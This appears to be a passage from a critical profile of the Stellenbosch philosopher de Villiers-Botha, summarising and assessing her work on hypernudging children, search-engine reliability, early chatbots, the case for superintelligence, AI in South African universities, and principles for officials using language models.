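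Her students worked on much more than AI. Stellenbosch University lists five master's and two doctoral students whom she supervised that year. Besides Smith, Fred Knoetze graduated with distinction after writing a thesis on why science succeeds at making predictions. The three continuing master's students were writing about brain transplants, autism and tests for consciousness. One doctoral student was using the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler to ask what the philosophy of technology can contribute in the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human influence. The other was defending virtue ethics against psychologists' doubts that people have stable characters. Only Smith's thesis and the one on Stiegler were plainly about technology, so she was still supervising work in her earlier subjects.

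That year she also co-chaired the organising committee of the Philosophical Society of Southern Africa, reviewed papers for the ethics journal *Utilitas*, and examined theses for the universities of Johannesburg and Pretoria as well as her own. She moderated the two Philosophy and Ethics modules that all third- and fourth-year engineering students must take. She obtained funding for Stamatiou's fellowship, and shared a grant with researchers from the Open Africa Institute for a project on improvising music with a robot called NAO.

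As of July 2026, the latest report in Stellenbosch University's *Centre for Applied Ethics Annual Reports* was for 2023, and no comparable account exists for the years since.

### Teaching

De Villiers-Botha teaches undergraduates in their first and second years, and postgraduates up to master's level. Her current courses, as Stellenbosch University lists them, are:

- First year: Introduction to Moral Argumentation, on ancient Greek and medieval philosophy
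- Second year: Philosophy of Mind
- Honours: Philosophy of AI
- Postgraduate diploma: History of Philosophy, and AI and Data Ethics
- MPhil in Applied Ethics: Introduction to Data Ethics

Her undergraduate teaching is mainly in the history of philosophy and the subject she trained in. Her courses on AI and data start at honours level, the fourth year of study in South Africa.

In 2023 she developed a specialisation in the ethics of AI for the MPhil, a master's degree for working professionals that the Centre offers every second year. Until then, students could choose between bioethics, business ethics, environmental ethics, and social and political ethics. The university approved the new specialisation for 2025.

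The specialisation covers the design, development and use of AI systems, and the societies in which people build and use them. Students attend two week-long sessions on campus, one each semester, and complete assignments and an exam. They also write a thesis of 20,000 to 30,000 words, which counts for half the final mark. Applicants normally need an honours degree or postgraduate diploma in philosophy or applied ethics, but the Centre also considers people from related fields whose studies included a good deal of ethics. The minimum average is 65%, although Stellenbosch University's *MPhil specialisation in AI ethics* recommends at least 70%.

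The AI ethics stream probably held its first class in 2025. In September 2024 Stellenbosch University was inviting applications for the 2025 programme, with the ethics of AI among the choices. A 2025 start would also fit the two-year cycle, since the next intake, according to the university's *MPhil in Applied Ethics*, is in 2027, with de Villiers-Botha as the contact for applicants in AI ethics. But the university has published no student numbers or course report that would confirm a 2025 class, and the stream may have attracted too few students to run.

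Her course list does not settle the matter either. It shows the same MPhil course, Introduction to Data Ethics, in October 2025 and July 2026, with no separate entry for the new specialisation. That course may be her part of the stream, or an older one she taught to students in other streams.

### Present posts

De Villiers-Botha is a senior lecturer and recently became head of department, a post Hall held in 2023. In October 2025 Stellenbosch University described her only as a senior lecturer and head of the Unit. By March 2026 it had added head of department, so she probably took over between those dates. Several of the colleagues she now leads, including Woermann and Louise du Toit, are professors. She still heads the Unit, so she is responsible for both running the department and building up one of its newest areas of teaching.

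Outside Stellenbosch, she belongs to the Global AI Ethics Consortium, hosted by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich. Eleven academics formed it in April 2020 to coordinate independent research on frameworks and guidelines for AI, and it has since grown to more than 34 members, according to IEAI's *Global AI Ethics Consortium* (2025). She was already a member in 2023, when she spoke at the Munich forum.

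The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab also lists her as co-editor of its AI & Human Rights Index. The post connects her with Walker's university and with a subject that Stellenbosch and Munich have worked on together. Brand (2025) reported in *International policy dialogue* that the School for Data Science and Computational Thinking and the Munich institute held a meeting on AI and human rights in August 2025 with scholars from Munich's other large university.

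## What has she argued about AI?

De Villiers-Botha's first paper on technology was about hypernudging, or steering people's choices with online prompts that continually adjust to data about each person. A school cafeteria that puts healthy food at the front of the counter nudges every pupil in the same way. A hypernudge differs from person to person and changes with each person's mood or habits.

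### Children and search engines

In *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone* (2021), Smith and de Villiers-Botha argued that companies should not hypernudge children. One of their examples was Hello Barbie, a talking doll that its maker has since discontinued. The doll asked a child which shop in a toy town each relative would like to run. If the child chose the pet shop for her father, the doll asked which animals he liked best, and the answers shaped its later conversations with her.

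They used a historical view of autonomy, on which a decision is someone's own only if the values behind it also developed without illegitimate interference. A woman who grew up in an isolated cult and now endorses its teachings has not chosen them freely, even if nobody is pressuring her today. Children are still forming their values, so interference in childhood can affect their decisions for life.

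Smith and de Villiers-Botha argued that interference is legitimate only if it benefits the person or protects others, and if whoever interferes has a mandate from society and answers for the results. Parents and teachers usually meet these conditions, but a company that wants to sell more dolls does not. They thought a platform lacks the mandate even to prompt a teenager to talk to their parents when it notices signs of depression.

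They found a gap in the European Union's data protection regulation and South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). Both laws deal mainly with privacy and consent, so a company may use a child's data for hypernudging once a parent has consented to its use. They favoured a "clean data slate", a ban on storing data about children below a certain age.

The demand for a mandate also counts against television advertisements for sweets, which influence children for profit. To single out hypernudging, they needed to show that it is much more powerful, but their evidence was mixed. Their most striking example was a campaign by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to discourage young people in Trinidad and Tobago from voting in 2010, but they conceded that its effect may be hard to determine. The clean slate also conflicts with their exception for helpful nudges, because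 somebody has to hold data on a depressed child to notice the depression.

The next year, in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, de Villiers-Botha asked whether people can rely on Google Search to check facts. She judged it by its "veritistic value", the philosopher Alvin Goldman's term for how far a practice tends to give people true beliefs. Thomas Simpson had assessed Google in 2012 and worried mainly that two people who type the same query may see different pages and each learn only one side, even if all the pages are reliable. He assumed that Google had a commercial reason to keep its results reliable, since good results attract users, who attract advertisers.

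De Villiers-Botha replied that what seems relevant to a user may not be reliable. Google infers what people want partly from their past browsing and that of similar users. Someone who watched conspiracy videos because a platform kept recommending them may look like someone who wants more. In an experiment she cited, researchers gave new user profiles different browsing histories, and Google News returned results with a matching political slant. She concluded that people who search in good faith are often not to blame for the false beliefs they pick up, and that telling them to check their facts online is not much help. She wanted search engines to show users how much reliability had counted in a ranking.

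She acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much personalisation affects results, and that Google denies personalising its rankings. In her most memorable example, the top news result for "final election results" a week after the 2016 US election was a blog that falsely reported that Donald Trump had won the popular vote. She thought somebody had probably manipulated the ranking, so personalisation was probably not the cause. Her evidence therefore better supports the claim that outsiders cannot tell how reliable the rankings are than the claim that personalisation makes them unreliable. More openness might also help manipulators, a risk she mentioned only in a footnote.

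### Chatbots in 2023

On 1 March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stellenbosch republished *Risks and limitations of ChatGPT and Bing Chat*, an opinion piece de Villiers-Botha had written for the website News24. In it, she drew on a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues to describe three risks.

Her first concern was bias, because LLMs learn mostly from internet text, and young men from rich countries write a disproportionate share of it. Part of the training data for GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. She also argued that LLMs do not understand language and are only "autocomplete on steroids". Her last concern was that people readily credit a fluent machine with insight, which makes its mistakes more convincing and makes it a cheap source of propaganda. She concluded that chatbots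 were not ready for web search and left open whether they ever would be.

Those claims were about the chatbots of early 2023. Her warnings about bias and invented facts still apply, and she repeated them with two co-authors in July 2026. Her view that LLMs are mere mimics has held up less well. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No training text contained this proof, and its correctness does not depend on how convincing it sounds. De Villiers-Botha could still hold that such models understand nothing, but we could then infer much less from this about what they can do than she suggested in 2023.

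### What good is superintelligence?

In September 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote of a future in which AI would help fix the climate and discover all of physics. The next month, *Business Insider* reported that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wanted to commit fully to data centres because the world would miss its climate goals anyway. In a draft of *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, de Villiers-Botha asked whether this is a sensible gamble. The final version is a chapter in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026), a Springer collection edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann. Stellenbosch University dates the chapter to 2025, although the book was due out in May 2026.

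She thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches general human performance across most tasks, could take over dangerous work and drudgery, and that this would justify some risks. Her doubts were about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

De Villiers-Botha, who had long argued that philosophers should learn from evolution, thought that predictions of superintelligence often badly oversimplify intelligence by treating it as a single scale, with animals below humans and the machine above them. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees are good at different things, and each has the abilities its way of life requires. An extra ability can be a burden because it uses energy or brings in more information to sort through. So calling a machine more intelligent means little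 unless we say what it is better at and what it is for.

Bostrom's definition does not need a single scale, though the point about animals is a good one. A machine would satisfy the definition by beating people in nearly every field, one field at a time. The comparison with animals better supports a narrower claim in the draft, that fluency in language is no evidence of scientific creativity. That doubt was reasonable in 2024, but the local smoothing proof has since weakened it a good deal, at least for mathematics. The proof is much weaker evidence about social skills or general wisdom, where no proof checker can confirm that an answer is right.

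De Villiers-Botha then considered a machine with the greatest possible ability along every dimension. She argued that nobody knew how to build one and that it was unclear whether current methods could produce even AGI. The machine would also need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change might come too late.

The claim about time does not follow. Knowing what to ignore is part of intelligence, and she pointed out that all intelligent creatures can do it. A machine with every mental ability at its maximum would have this one too, so it would not have to work through everything it knew. The objection that nobody knows how to build such a machine remains.

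A more limited machine would be more useful. It would work on human problems to human deadlines, and would surpass people only in the abilities those problems require. But she found almost no explanation of which abilities these are, or of how superhuman wisdom would end poverty. In limiting the machine, its designers might also remove an ability it needed. One way to make sure it could cope with the human world would be to copy the human brain, but scientists do not understand the brain well enough to do that.

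Believers in superintelligence often reply that people will not have to design it themselves, because once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems could build a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. De Villiers-Botha briefly addressed the idea, noting that sceptics question its assumptions.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they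 had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

AI is speeding up AI research, but in Epoch AI's test it could not replace the researchers who had the idea. This falls short of an intelligence explosion, though it is more progress than one would expect from de Villiers-Botha's draft, where she wrote that there was no reason to be confident that superintelligence is possible.

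Her best argument in the draft is about coordination, and it does not depend on how fast AI improves. Problems such as pollution and hunger persist partly because many people and governments act in their own short-term interest, so solving them, unlike proving a theorem, requires persuading others to act differently. A solution would also have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and be cheap and quick enough to carry out in time, and there may not be one. Governments already know that burning less coal would slow climate change, and hearing it from a cleverer adviser might not change what they do.

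The argument is less persuasive if the machine can invent things. If it designed a power source much cheaper than coal, people would switch out of self-interest. De Villiers-Botha granted that a cheap and easy fix was possible, but thought there was a significant chance that none would appear. Some promised benefits also require less coordination than others. She quoted predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that included an end to illness, and it is easier to get patients to take a new drug than to get governments to agree on emissions.

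She also doubted that a useful machine would stay safe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. Some philosophers dismiss the alignment problem because a maximally intelligent machine would understand what people want. She set this argument aside because she did not expect such a machine. A more limited machine would presumably understand people well enough to be less likely to wipe them out by mistake. But she agreed with Daniel Dennett that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. Humans can override the goals that evolution gave them, and a machine that could find strategies nobody had found before would need similar freedom. It might then choose goals that are bad for people.

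This conflates the freedom to choose a method with the freedom to choose a goal. OpenAI's models found their own way to the local smoothing proof, but mathematicians had set the problem. A system can evidently solve something that people could not while people still decide what it works on. Alignment remains a problem, because a system can do harm in how it pursues a goal that someone else gave it, and a machine could fully understand what people want without caring about it.

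De Villiers-Botha concluded that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Without it, she argued, people should assume that an attempt to build a superintelligence that solves their problems is much more likely to fail than to succeed. Speeding up AI development in ways that harm the climate would therefore be an unacceptable risk.

A gamble can be worth taking even when it will probably fail. A 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 is worth 5 on average, which outweighs a certain harm of 4. De Villiers-Botha answered that nobody is obliged to accept this kind of reasoning and that the promised benefits are close to wishful thinking. But her draft doesn't estimate how much warming faster AI development would cause. Without that estimate, her warning that the attempt could itself lead to human extinction is also an extraordinary claim.

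### Universities and government in South Africa

Her work on South Africa is more practical. In 2024 she published a paper on AI in higher education, based on her talk to the Council on Higher Education. One of its examples is a program that screens university applicants. Applicants from historically disadvantaged schools may have lower marks than others who are no more capable of succeeding at university. If the training data include few such applicants, the program will make more accurate predictions for everyone else and wrongly reject more applicants from these schools. Hiding the school's name may not help, because other details can reveal it. Treating applicants with equal marks the same would keep out people who deserve a place, while adjusting for the school breaks another common rule of fairness. People have to choose between these approaches, however good the software is.

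She also argued that lecturers should not make students use a commercial chatbot for an assignment, because the company could profile them and the better versions cost money. She thought oral exams were probably the best way to check that students had done their own work, but that large classes made them hard to arrange. In her view, a university that buys an automated tutor lets the supplier make some of the decisions about what to teach and how.

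She saw little value for most teaching and research in technologies that are not always factually accurate. This standard is too strict, since textbooks and lecturers also make mistakes. It would be more useful to know how often a system is wrong and whether students can tell. Stellenbosch University lists her forthcoming paper on predictive systems, *Predictive AI as (Theory-Driven) Science*.

In a December 2023 News24 article, de Villiers-Botha (2023) complained that South Africa was falling behind while other governments wrote rules for AI. She called the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, pioneering. Later events have mostly supported her complaint. TechCabal's *Ahead of April review, South Africa's AI policy faces pressure to deliver* (2025) described a policy process that still lacked clear direction, two years after Rwanda had approved its own policy. The South African government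 did produce a draft, which would have tied the use of AI to constitutional rights such as equality, dignity and privacy. It had withdrawn the draft by 4 May 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

Some South African laws already cover AI. The law firm Michalsons points out that POPIA, for example, allows people to challenge automated decisions that significantly affect them. But legislators wrote most of these laws without AI in mind. IT-Online reports that Nokuthula Olorunju, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town, called for a binding framework to replace the country's "wait-and-see" approach.

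Officials can already use LLMs in their own work, whatever happens to the national policy. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, proposed five principles for doing so. Suppose an official is writing a policy brief on whether universities should screen applicants automatically, and wants an LLM to summarise the public's comments and write a first draft. The principles would apply as follows:

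- Control: the official decides which tasks to give the LLM, and the department chooses the model and where the data go. Its staff stay able to do the work themselves.
- Rigour: the official checks the LLM's facts and figures against the original sources, and asks a specialist where necessary.
- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision that the LLM contributed to, including the final recommendation.
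- Fairness: the official asks whom the LLM may have overlooked, such as rural applicants or people who commented in isiXhosa, and looks for their views elsewhere.
- Transparency: the brief includes a note on what the LLM did. A summary of public comments needs a fuller note than a grammar check.

Fourie and colleagues compared an LLM to a calculator, except that it returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of an exact answer. They argued that an LLM does not understand what it is doing, so it is not an author, and using it without saying so is not plagiarism. In their view, officials should still disclose its use, because people need to know how a policy came about if they are to accept it as legitimate. The comparison loses most of its force without exact answers, since people use calculators because they do not have to check the results.

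The principles are sensible, but rigour is harder to achieve than it sounds. Fourie and colleagues recommended LLMs partly because they can search more text than a team could read. If 5,000 people comment on the brief, the official can check every comment that the LLM quotes, but won't find any important ones it left out that way. To find those, the official would have to read all the comments, or at least a random sample, and the principles do not specify how much checking is enough.

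Fourie and colleagues disclosed that they had also used an LLM on their own document, to help collect and synthesise sources, criticise parts of the text, draft the summary table and edit the final version. They said they had verified all the facts and sources, and took responsibility for the content. They did not name the model or say whether they had checked whose views it might have missed.
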